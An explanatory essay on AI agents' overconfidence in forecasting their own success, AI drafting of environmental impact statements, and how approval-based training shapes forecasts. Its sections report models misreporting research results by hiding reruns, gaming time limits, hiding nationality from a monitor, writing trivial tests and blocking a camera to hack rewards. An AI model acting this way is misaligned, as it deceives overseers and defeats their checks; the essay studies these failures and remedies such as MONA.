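A rejected railway is never built, so its forecast can't be checked, but researchers can test AI agents on every task they forecast. They can pick tasks at random, ask for a forecast on each one, and let the agent attempt them all. No official screens out the unpromising tasks, so selection bias can't explain the errors. In one such experiment, published in February 2026, models that had solved 22% to 35% of their tasks estimated on average that they had solved 61% to 77%.

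### One hundred software tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. A solution changes about 107 lines across four files on average, and automated tests check whether it works. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks as coding agents. For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success.

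The researchers asked for this estimate at several stages. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, it saw what the coding agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it saw the finished patch (the proposed code changes) and could explore the changed program. In a variant of this last stage, the researchers told the estimating agent to look for bugs before estimating.

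| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average is well above the true rate. The estimates also did poorly on the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Answering "50%" to every question would score 0.25. All nine sets of estimates in the table did worse, scoring between 0.26 and 0.77.

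No approval depended on the answers, so there was little reason to slant them deliberately, unless training had already taught the models to sound confident. General optimism is a better explanation, although a model may overestimate its chances for quite different reasons than a railway planner does.

The size of the gap also depends on the tasks. Benchmark designers look for problems that current models often fail. A model that always answered "73%" would be perfectly calibrated on easier work where it succeeded 73% of the time. The 38-point gap for GPT-5.2-Codex is therefore a poor guide to its overconfidence on everyday jobs. A reviewer with a record of past results can also correct for a constant gap, but estimates that don't separate good patches from bad ones are much harder to correct.

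### Could the models tell good patches from bad ones?

Kaddour and colleagues measured discrimination with a statistic called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen task the model solved received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
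|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

After the work, all three models' predictions were close to chance. Under the ordinary review, a company that automatically accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70% would have accepted 72% of the failed patches across the three models.

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work, when they had less information. The differences and the samples are small, with only 22 successes for Gemini, so chance could explain the result. But one case shows how seeing the patch might make an estimate worse. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Beforehand, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the coder would need to know the exact name of an internal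 setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the agent gave 82%, but the patch failed.

The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell steadily as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. Its estimates fell a little more on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points against 38), whereas doubt caused by real trouble should have grown faster on the tasks it failed. For GPT and Gemini, the size of the fall was not significantly related to the outcome. A supervisor who stopped every agent whose confidence was falling would have stopped many that were about to succeed.

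### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered its average estimates by 12 to 15 points and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. Another failed patch, for the Open Library website, was meant to make a book identifier appear in search results. In the ordinary review, the agent judged the one-line change consistent with the code around it and gave an estimate of 85%. When told to look for bugs, it traced what happened to the identifier afterwards, found that a later function would leave it out, and gave an estimate of 25%.

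GPT's average improvement, however, came from lowering its estimates almost equally for good and bad patches, by 11 points on those that worked and 12 points on those that didn't. A reviewer could have got the same result more easily by subtracting a standard amount from each estimate, much as governments add a standard uplift to construction budgets. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. A reviewer would want the larger drop on bad patches, but neither model's difference was statistically significant.

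Even with the new instruction, 45% of failed patches still received an estimate of at least 70%.

### When three models agree

Asking several models may not correct for one model's overconfidence, because they can all make the same mistake. Kaddour and colleagues counted an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success and checked how often three models agreed. Under standard questioning before the work, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

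Shared predictions of success were correct less often than any single model succeeded, probably because each model made its own attempt. Presumably all three attempts had to work for a shared prediction to be correct. The agreement was also weaker evidence than it appears. Gemini's average estimate was 99%, so it predicted success on virtually every task and its vote gave the reviewer almost no information. Agreement among the three models depended mostly on whether GPT and Claude both gave more than 50%.

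In the bug-finding reviews, the three models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and most of those agreements were wrong (38% were correct). These reviews took place after the work, so the comparison changes both the type of review and its timing. Some of the gain may also come from shared predictions of failure, which are more likely to be right when most attempts fail.

In a smaller test with 25 tasks, handing a patch to a different company's model would not have removed the overconfidence. GPT and Gemini gave estimates that were too high for both their own patches and each other's. A preference for their own work does not fully explain this, because both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

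### Newer models and other kinds of work

Developers have since replaced all three models, but later studies of other agents also found overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate, and suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimating agents in the software experiment were just as overconfident before anyone had written any code.

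*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. All of them were overconfident. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of tasks and by 15 on a harder set, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. Every model lowered its forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than its success rate fell.

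In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long a task would take and then timed the work. The agents mostly overestimated the time, unlike people, who tend to underestimate it (the planning fallacy). A reviewer should therefore not assume that an agent is optimistic about everything, because the same plan may overstate both the time needed and the chance of success.

Predictions that a long task will succeed call for caution because the task can fail at any step. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine recent models on programming tasks in which each step builds on the agent's earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, passed 57% of the individual steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts. If a plan has ten independent steps, each 95% likely to work, the whole plan has only about a 60% chance of working. A reviewer who finds each step plausible can therefore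 easily overestimate the plan's chance of success.

The test also shows that some failures are hard for anyone to predict. Each model tried every task four times. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once. On those tasks, therefore, only about 37% of its attempts succeeded. Even a forecaster who knew which tasks those were would often be wrong about a given attempt.

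When models research a question, they can judge their results much better after finishing than partway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.85. Halfway through, no signal tested, including stated confidence, exceeded 0.60.

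They attribute the difference to agents changing direction. In one run, an agent looked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches before it found the right man with a new combination of search terms. The early confidence figures were for approaches the agent later abandoned. On one set of questions, 87% of the runs included at least one such change of direction.

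The final confidence was probably better than in the software experiment because an agent can confirm an answer directly on a web page, whereas a patch can look right and still fail a test. The two studies largely agree on early forecasts. A person approving a plan has to decide before the work starts, when the agent knows least about how it will go.

### Plans for impossible tasks

An agent that submits a plan implies that the plan can work. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) checked this implied forecast. The researchers wrote 50 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. The models read an ordinary description of each task, while formal rules determined which actions were possible in each situation, whether the plan reached the goal, and whether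 any plan could. In the hospital tasks, for example, discharging a patient leaves the bed dirty, and a plan that overlooks this can fail several steps later.

The four models came from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, which were already old when the study appeared in October 2026. The researchers chose them because they don't reason at length before answering. The success rates are probably a poor guide to current models, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

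The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the models had to write a complete plan in advance, but the best solved only 40% when they acted step by step and could check the situation at any time. Acting step by step should not have been harder, because an agent could read the description, write a full plan and carry it out. But the agents checked the situation before only 7% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to do so when unsure. About two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action the rules did not allow.

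Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. The models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts at those tasks, or 9%. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts. When a model reported that a task was impossible, it was therefore right 32 times out of 33. When a model made no such report, the reviewer learned very little, because the chance that the task was impossible fell only from 20% to just under 19%.

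In some runs, the researchers had the same model review each action before the agent took it. This reviewer saw exactly what the agent had seen and could not independently check the situation. With the reviewer, 66% of runs ended in a forbidden action, compared with 67% without it. The reviewer did not recognise any of the impossible tasks.

### Write-ups that overstated results

The researchers in the experiments above chose what the models had to forecast, but an agent writing a plan or a report decides what to mention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a summary of a study by the research group Epoch AI, shows what can go wrong. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors to invent a better method for training AI models. It compared their work with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

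Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Yet both write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements.

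This is selection bias again, within a single project. The best of ten runs makes a useless method look better than it is, just as the best of ten forecasts does for a plan. The number is a real measurement, so a reviewer who checks it will find nothing wrong. The reviewer has to know about the other nine runs to spot the problem.

The write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye write that the reports "weren't directly untrue". They could not tell whether the cause was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and the study covers a single research problem. But their practical conclusion, that a person has to check the work behind the report, holds for any of these causes.

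A second AI may not be able to judge how far to trust such a result. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a test in which a supervising agent read other agents' data analyses and code. It then estimated how often repeating an analysis with slightly different but reasonable choices would produce a more positive conclusion. The correlation between its estimates and the actual frequency was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect, but only 0.18 when there was no effect and a warning would have been most useful.

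### Forecasting questions set by other people

Despite these results, the best AI systems come close to the best human forecasters in contests. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments for bots, programs that research a question and submit a probability. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the tournament questions come from the Metaculus community, and a chosen group of professional forecasters answers some of them for comparison. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events that would be settled between January and May.

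Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The professionals kept an advantage as individuals, with four finishing ahead of every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another comparison, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this conclusion. It argues that an AI that follows market prices will overreact when the market does, and that AI has not equalled Good Judgment's superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment sells their forecasts, so it has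 an interest in the answer, and it admits that its sample is small. It also points out that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. The bots' results on those questions may therefore not show how well they would predict the effects of a mine over decades.

Better models alone don't explain the contrast with the software experiment. The spring tournament began in January 2026, a month before Kaddour and colleagues published their results, and the best bots were already close to the professionals.

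What a forecast covers depends on who picks the questions. A bot in a forecasting contest has to answer whatever the organisers ask, including questions where the likely answer is unwelcome. An agent writing up its own project can describe its method at length and leave out the reruns, much as an impact statement can cover trout and omit weeds.

Contest questions also have to resolve, meaning that at a set date someone can establish what happened and score the forecast. Developers see those scores and can improve their bots, with prize money as an incentive. But an agent's claim that a change will "make the code easier to maintain" may never be scored, because it is too vague to be proved wrong, like an impact statement's claim that a road "may affect" the trout.

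But these two differences can't explain the software results, because there the researchers chose the question and automated tests determined the answer. The remaining difference is that the models were forecasting the results of their own work. A contest bot forecasting an election predicts events that other people control, and it can look up polls and past elections. The estimating agents had the task and the code, but no record of how often their model had succeeded at similar tasks. The lack of a record may matter more than favouritism, since the models also overestimated each other's patches. If so, providing one would help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explores a related remedy, training agents on the actual outcomes of their tasks.

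The contest results also slightly overstate how well AI forecasts in ordinary use. They cover the ten best bots, which developers had built for forecasting, whereas an employee who asks a coding agent whether its plan will work is relying on a tool that isn't specialised for that task. Even among the forecasting bots, a team of all 274 in the summer tournament lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

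### Does the forecast govern what the agent does?

An agent can make its own forecast come true, which a contest bot usually can't do, and sometimes the way it does so defeats the purpose. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on a task for a set time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs they reviewed in detail, the agent appeared to finish early and then waited until the time was up. If the agent had forecast that the work would take the full time, a reviewer who checked only the elapsed time would have marked the forecast correct.

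An agent may accurately predict a bad effect and still cause it. The records of the Epoch AI study show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, but carried on anyway. This can also happen when other people could get hurt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a model could call an action harmful when asked and still take it.

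## What happens when AI drafts the environmental statement?

In the experiments above, AI agents mostly forecast the results of their own work. US federal agencies are also starting to use language models to write about the effects of other people's projects, including in environmental impact statements. In the main test of this use, the best agent's drafts averaged 3.75 out of 5 when graders compared them with published statements. The score measures how closely the drafts resemble approved documents, and nobody checked whether the drafts' predictions would come true.

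### A library of past statements

The US Department of Energy funds a project called PermitAI at its Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The project's staff have collected past NEPA documents in a searchable corpus called NEPATEC. The corpus held more than 80,000 documents in mid-2025, according to *Workshop Summary Report on Using AI Tools* (Nally, Parker and colleagues, 2025). A year later it held more than 140,000, covering over 50 years, according to the laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026).

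Officials can use SearchNEPA to search the corpus in plain language. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes ChatNEPA, which answers questions; EngageNEPA, which groups and summarises public comments; and language models that draft sections of impact statements.

AI may have its widest effect on much shorter documents. At Idaho National Laboratory, a tool called AI Scope Assist writes project descriptions for categorical exclusions, the lightest kind of review. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), an analysis of the corpus, found that 91% of energy-related federal actions were categorically excluded from fuller review. If a description wrongly places a project in an excluded category, nobody will forecast its effects.

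The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's federal land, issued an order on adopting AI in September 2025. The order covers permitting and requires a "human-in-the-loop", according to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The phrase means that a person must take part, but it doesn't specify how much that person has to check. It applies both to an official who reads a draft for tone and to one who reruns the groundwater model.

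The second official needs time and expertise. Beveridge & Diamond point out that agencies have been cutting staff while trying to speed up their reviews. At the workshop that Nally and colleagues describe, some practitioners worried that losing experienced staff would leave agencies less able to evaluate the AI tools' output.

### 102 drafting tasks

Researchers first tested whether models could read impact statements. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) introduced NEPAQuAD, a set of questions about existing statements, with answers and the relevant passages. GPT-4 and NEPA experts produced the set.

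In May 2026, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and OpenAI presented *DraftNEPABench*, a writing test for AI agents. Nineteen experts who had worked on impact statements created its 102 tasks from 22 published statements covering 19 agencies. In each task, an agent writes one section. The original sections average 1,266 words.

In one task, the agent must describe land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. It receives the source documents used for the published section, an outline of five paragraphs and a list of points to cover, such as what the public can see of the site and how brightly it is lit at night. A grader then compares the draft with the published section and scores it from 1 (missing or seriously flawed) to 5 (fully correct and complete) on criteria written for that task.

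Acharya and colleagues tested three coding agents, which could open files, search the web and revise their work. They also tested the underlying models without these tools, giving each one passages that a search program had picked from the sources. Each system wrote five drafts per task, and three language models graded every draft five times. The table gives average scores for the agents and for GPT-5, the best of the models tested without tools.

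| System | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without agent tools | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| Codex CLI (GPT-5) | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 |

All four systems scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. GPT-5 without tools wrote almost as clearly as Codex but scored a full point lower for accuracy. An official could not have judged the drafts' accuracy from how clearly they were written.

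The experts graded drafts for 25 of the tasks. They gave Claude Code 4.10, Gemini CLI 3.43 and Codex 3.19, agreeing with the model graders that Claude Code was best but reversing the order of the other two. They saw only the draft that the model graders had rated highest out of each agent's five, which probably made the agents look somewhat better than they usually are. The experts had also written the tasks. Other experts who graded a sample of the same drafts found that the original scores were not generally inflated, though they were stricter about accuracy.

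The agents made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini CLI put data in the wrong place, was imprecise about geography, cited sources inaccurately and used generic NEPA language. Fixing some of Codex's drafts would have taken more work than writing the sections from scratch. Claude Code made occasional data errors and wrote long sections, which is a drawback when the law limits the number of pages. But in several cases the experts found its sections as good as the published ones or better.

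Developers have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher. When it announced the results, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents tested could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. If five hours is 15%, a subsection takes about 33 hours to draft without an agent and 28 with one. OpenAI expects average approval times to fall from months to weeks, but a saving of this size could not do that by itself.

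### When the published statement was wrong

Most of the tasks don't involve a forecast. Of the 100 tasks in the main set, 53 involve only describing the existing environment, and 40 include the project's expected consequences. The other seven cover mitigation, alternatives and the purpose of the project.

Agents did no worse on forecasts than on descriptions of existing conditions. By the paper's criteria, the tasks rated easiest for people only describe existing conditions, while tasks at the third of the four difficulty levels all include consequences. Averaged over the three model graders, Claude Code scored 3.61 on the easiest tasks and 3.86 on the third-level ones, a small gap that could be chance. Predicting what a project will do to a river should be harder than describing the river, but the agents probably didn't have to predict anything, because the specialists' reports they were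 given often contained the conclusions.

A grader who compares a draft with the published section cannot reward a correct forecast where the published one was wrong. Of the 17 American metal mines whose statements forecast a low impact on surface water with mitigation, ten breached the standards. In a benchmark built from those 17 statements, a model that always wrote "low impact" would match all of them, while a model that foresaw every result would match only seven.

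| Model | Agrees with the published statement | Agrees with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes "low impact" | 17 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Foresees every result | 7 of 17 | 17 of 17 |

The benchmark would rank the useless model first.

Something similar happened on a small scale in DraftNEPABench, where some of the published sections contained outdated regulatory information. Agents that searched the web sometimes found newer information, and the model graders marked them down for departing from the original. Acharya and colleagues told the experts to accept newer information where appropriate, which they could do because current regulations are easy to look up. The same correction isn't possible for a forecast of whether a liner will leak in ten years.

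One could defend the benchmark on the grounds that specialists make the forecasts and the drafter's job is to report their findings faithfully. Comparing the draft with its sources is the right test of that reporting, and a draft that misreports them is worse whatever effects the project later has. The paper presents DraftNEPABench as a test of drafting and does not claim that it measures forecasting ability.

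But this defence holds only if the findings are sound, or at least if the drafter will notice when they are not. OpenAI cautions that models may not flag source material that is incomplete, inconsistent or out of date unless told to look for such problems. At the Zortman and Landusky mine, nobody had tested the rock before the 1979 statements. An agent drafting from the same material could have reported it accurately and still left out the acid drainage, which the human drafters also missed.

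Tools that draw on past statements can also repeat their errors. Saren explains that the laboratory's models learn recurring structures, standard wording and legal references from earlier statements, and that SearchNEPA compares mitigation measures and flags wording from statements that courts have upheld or struck down. This should help an agency avoid procedural mistakes. But a court can uphold a statement whose predictions later fail, because it judges the agency's procedure and reasoning at the time. A mitigation measure may also appear in hundreds of statements even though no one has measured whether it works. If many new statements copy the same overoptimistic sentence about liners, they will all contain the same error.

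### What a benchmark scored on outcomes would need

A benchmark that tests forecasts would have to ask for predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, each with a probability, such as "Copper in the stream below the mine will stay under the legal limit for ten years after opening." Its designers would then need measurements from before and after construction. They would also need an independent list of the effects that occurred, so that a model would lose points for leaving one out.

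The corpus could supply some of the outcomes. Companies that expand a mine often need a new statement, which may report what happened after the previous one. Kuipers and colleagues took many of their water measurements from such later statements. A researcher could pair early and late documents for the same site and give the model only the information available before the first approval.

It's harder to keep the outcome from the model. The pollution at Zortman and Landusky may be in the model's training data, and a model with web access can look it up. Removing the mine's name might not help, since its geology and layout could still identify it. The cleanest solution is to collect forecasts for projects that agencies are deciding on now, store them unchanged, and compare them with what happens. Results on construction noise or traffic could arrive within a few years, but acid drainage might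 take decades to appear, and by then the model would be obsolete.

The designers would also have to adjust each forecast to match what the company built, as with the offshore wind farms. They would need to check whether the model predicted breaches better than the base rate, which was 59% at the 17 mines, and ideally better than the original specialists.

Such a test needs many projects, because predictions about one site tend to fail together. With 100 independent projects and a true success rate of 60%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 5 points. That is enough to distinguish a good forecaster from a coin toss, but not two models a few points apart.

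### Citations to studies that do not exist

A reviewer can find some errors without waiting for any outcome. The clearest example is an invented citation, which language models sometimes produce when they have no real source for a claim.

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) documents a case from outside environmental law. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services changed the conditions for its teen pregnancy prevention grants to require applicants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the healthy body works. The department supported the idea with seven citations. A lawyer for the organisations challenging the change looked up each one and found that two articles did not exist. Three more had real authors but named journals that had never published them. The real articles the department might have meant did not support its claims.

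In August, a federal judge wrote that the studies cited in the department's notices appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that the judge blocked the changes. The judge inferred the use of AI from the kind of errors, and the ruling does not establish how the department wrote the notices.

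The false citations concerned a point on which the law required evidence. Congress had reserved three quarters of the money for copying programmes already proven effective, and the department had acknowledged that hardly any standards existed for teaching body literacy. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the citations supporting the claims that approval depends on, such as the forecast of clean water in a mine's environmental statement.

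Similar errors have appeared in other government documents. In April 2026, South Africa withdrew a draft policy on AI after 17 days because at least six of its 67 sources did not exist, according to Rest of World. In 2025, the White House published a report on children's health that cited nonexistent papers. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, found that the updated version replaced them with sources that supported the report's findings and reworded some of the findings.

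Replacing an invented citation with a real one after the conclusion is in print is a poor fix, because it doesn't show that the evidence led to the conclusion. A reviewer who finds an invented citation should ask what the claim was originally based on before accepting a replacement.

Software can check whether an article exists and which journal published it, but someone still has to read the article to see whether it supports the claim. A forecast can also be wrong even if every citation is sound. A citation check would have found nothing wrong with the 1981 statement for the Golden Sunlight mine, which discussed a real laboratory test that pointed to acid drainage and then explained the result away.

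### What a court might ask about an AI draft

American courts require an agency to take a "hard look" at a project's environmental effects before it decides. Saren argues that an agency may fail this test if it relies on an AI system whose reasoning it cannot trace or explain. An official who signs a forecast of a 10% loss of trout should be able to justify the figure by citing the survey and assumptions behind it, not just the model that produced it.

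Saren also asks who should set the rules. For decades the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued NEPA regulations that bound every agency. A federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that the council had no authority to do so, and in 2025 President Trump told the council to propose withdrawing them. Agencies have since written their own procedures, so they may also adopt different standards for AI, such as whether to keep a record of every prompt and source or only the finished text.

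It is uncertain how strictly judges will examine AI drafts. Saren expects closer scrutiny, partly because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. But that ruling concerns the meaning of laws, and in 2025 the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' factual judgements under NEPA. Beveridge & Diamond say it is unsettled whether courts will defer to decisions that rely on AI, and advise agencies and contractors to document the part people played in the decision.

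Saren proposes that courts examine the technical reliability of AI analysis under the Daubert standard, which federal judges use to decide whether to admit expert testimony. A judge can ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method and what its known error rate is. An agency could cite DraftNEPABench as evidence of how accurately an AI agent reports its sources, but the agency would need an audit comparing the statement's predictions with what happened to give an error rate for those predictions.

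## What does training on approval do to a forecast?

The people who write an impact statement may or may not learn from an agency's decision to reject it. But when an AI model writes the forecast, the developer can train the model on the reviewer's decision, which changes its later forecasts. Rewarding approval teaches the model to write forecasts that win approval, and these will be accurate only if the reviewer can tell an accurate forecast from a flattering one.

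### How an approval becomes a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a training program makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Suppose a coding agent writes six plans for the same task, and a reviewer approves two and rejects four. The developer scores each approval 1 and each rejection 0, so the average is one third. The program then adjusts the model slightly, making the wording and reasoning of the approved plans, which scored above average, more likely and those of the rejected plans less likely. It repeats this for thousands of tasks.

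The program uses only the scores, so if both approved plans played down a risk and the reviewer didn't notice, training strengthens that habit along with the good ones.

Training on approval therefore has a wider effect than selection bias among railways. An agency that picks a railway because its forecast happened to be too optimistic ends up with one disappointing railway. If a developer trains a model on such decisions, later forecasts are affected too, because the model tends to repeat whatever made the approved forecast attractive. It can't repeat chance errors, but it can keep omitting a caveat or choosing the more favourable of two assumptions.

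Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts. Suppose a reviewer approves 60% of candid forecasts, and approves flattering ones unless they spot the exaggeration. If the reviewer spots 30% of exaggerations, they approve 70% of flattering forecasts, so training that rewards only approval favours flattery.

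The developer could deduct a point for each exaggeration the reviewer spots. Flattery then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is less than candour scores. But the deduction also favours exaggerations that are hard to spot. If the model learns to write ones the reviewer catches only 10% of the time, flattery scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is more than candour scores. Baum warns that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor, and argues that it can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning. A model trained this way might therefore reason its way to the convenient forecast without writing down a different one.

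This argument about incentives doesn't show how quickly real models find such exaggerations. But models may not have to find them by chance. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports that during reinforcement learning a model sometimes considered how training might favour one forecast over another.

### Approval, outcome and accuracy

A developer can reward the measured outcome of the plan or the accuracy of its forecast instead of approval. Suppose an agent plans to move a company's website to a new server, and such moves work 60% of the time. The agent writes two versions of the same plan, one forecasting a 95% chance of success and the other 60%. The reviewer approves any plan with a forecast above 80%. The developer carries out both versions many times in a test environment, regardless of the reviewer's decision.

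| Reward | 95% forecast | 60% forecast | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (1 if the reviewer accepts) | 1 | 0 | 95% forecast |
| Outcome (1 if the move works), on average | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither |
| Brier score (lower is better), on average | 0.36 | 0.24 | 60% forecast |

The Brier score is the square of the forecast's error. When the move works, the 95% forecast scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and the 60% forecast scores 0.16. When it fails, they score 0.9025 and 0.36. Six successes in ten moves give the averages in the table. After a single successful move, the exaggerated forecast would score better, so a developer needs many results to reward accuracy reliably.

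Rewarding outcomes should make the agent better at moving websites, which probably matters more to the company than the forecast does. But it gives no feedback on the forecast. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models became overconfident during reinforcement learning, even when they had been well calibrated before. It explains that training on correct answers gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for knowledge.

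### Training on the overseer's foresight

Rewarding outcomes also favours tricks that make the measurement unreliable. An agent that moves the website and also writes the test of whether the move worked can earn its reward by writing an easy test. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want, through at least two steps that would not have been enough separately.

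Their remedy, developed at Google DeepMind, trains on approval deliberately. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it works as follows:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
3. The action's score is its immediate reward, if any, plus the overseer's prediction.
4. Training strengthens or weakens the action according to that score alone.

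Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that come later. Suppose an easy test scores 0.5 and lets the agent earn another 1.0 for code that passes it, while a thorough test scores 0.6 but the code then earns only 0.5. Ordinary training favours the easy test because its total is 1.5 rather than 1.1, whereas MONA compares only the tests' own scores and favours the thorough one.

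Farquhar and colleagues tried both methods in three simple settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score and wrote better code.

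In the loan setting, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed a teacher from Welsh to English and kept the finances identical, the summary became more sceptical. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions. The penalty does not seem to have caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the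 model still hid the information.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. Agents trained to plan far ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's predictions less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well.

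These experiments show that the method can work when the researchers knew which trick to look for. The language model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA moves the job of forecasting from the agent to the overseer, so the agent learns a strategy only if the overseer expects it to work. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have scored it low, and the program would not have learned to play it. A developer who uses MONA gives up some good strategies that nobody understands to avoid the bad ones.

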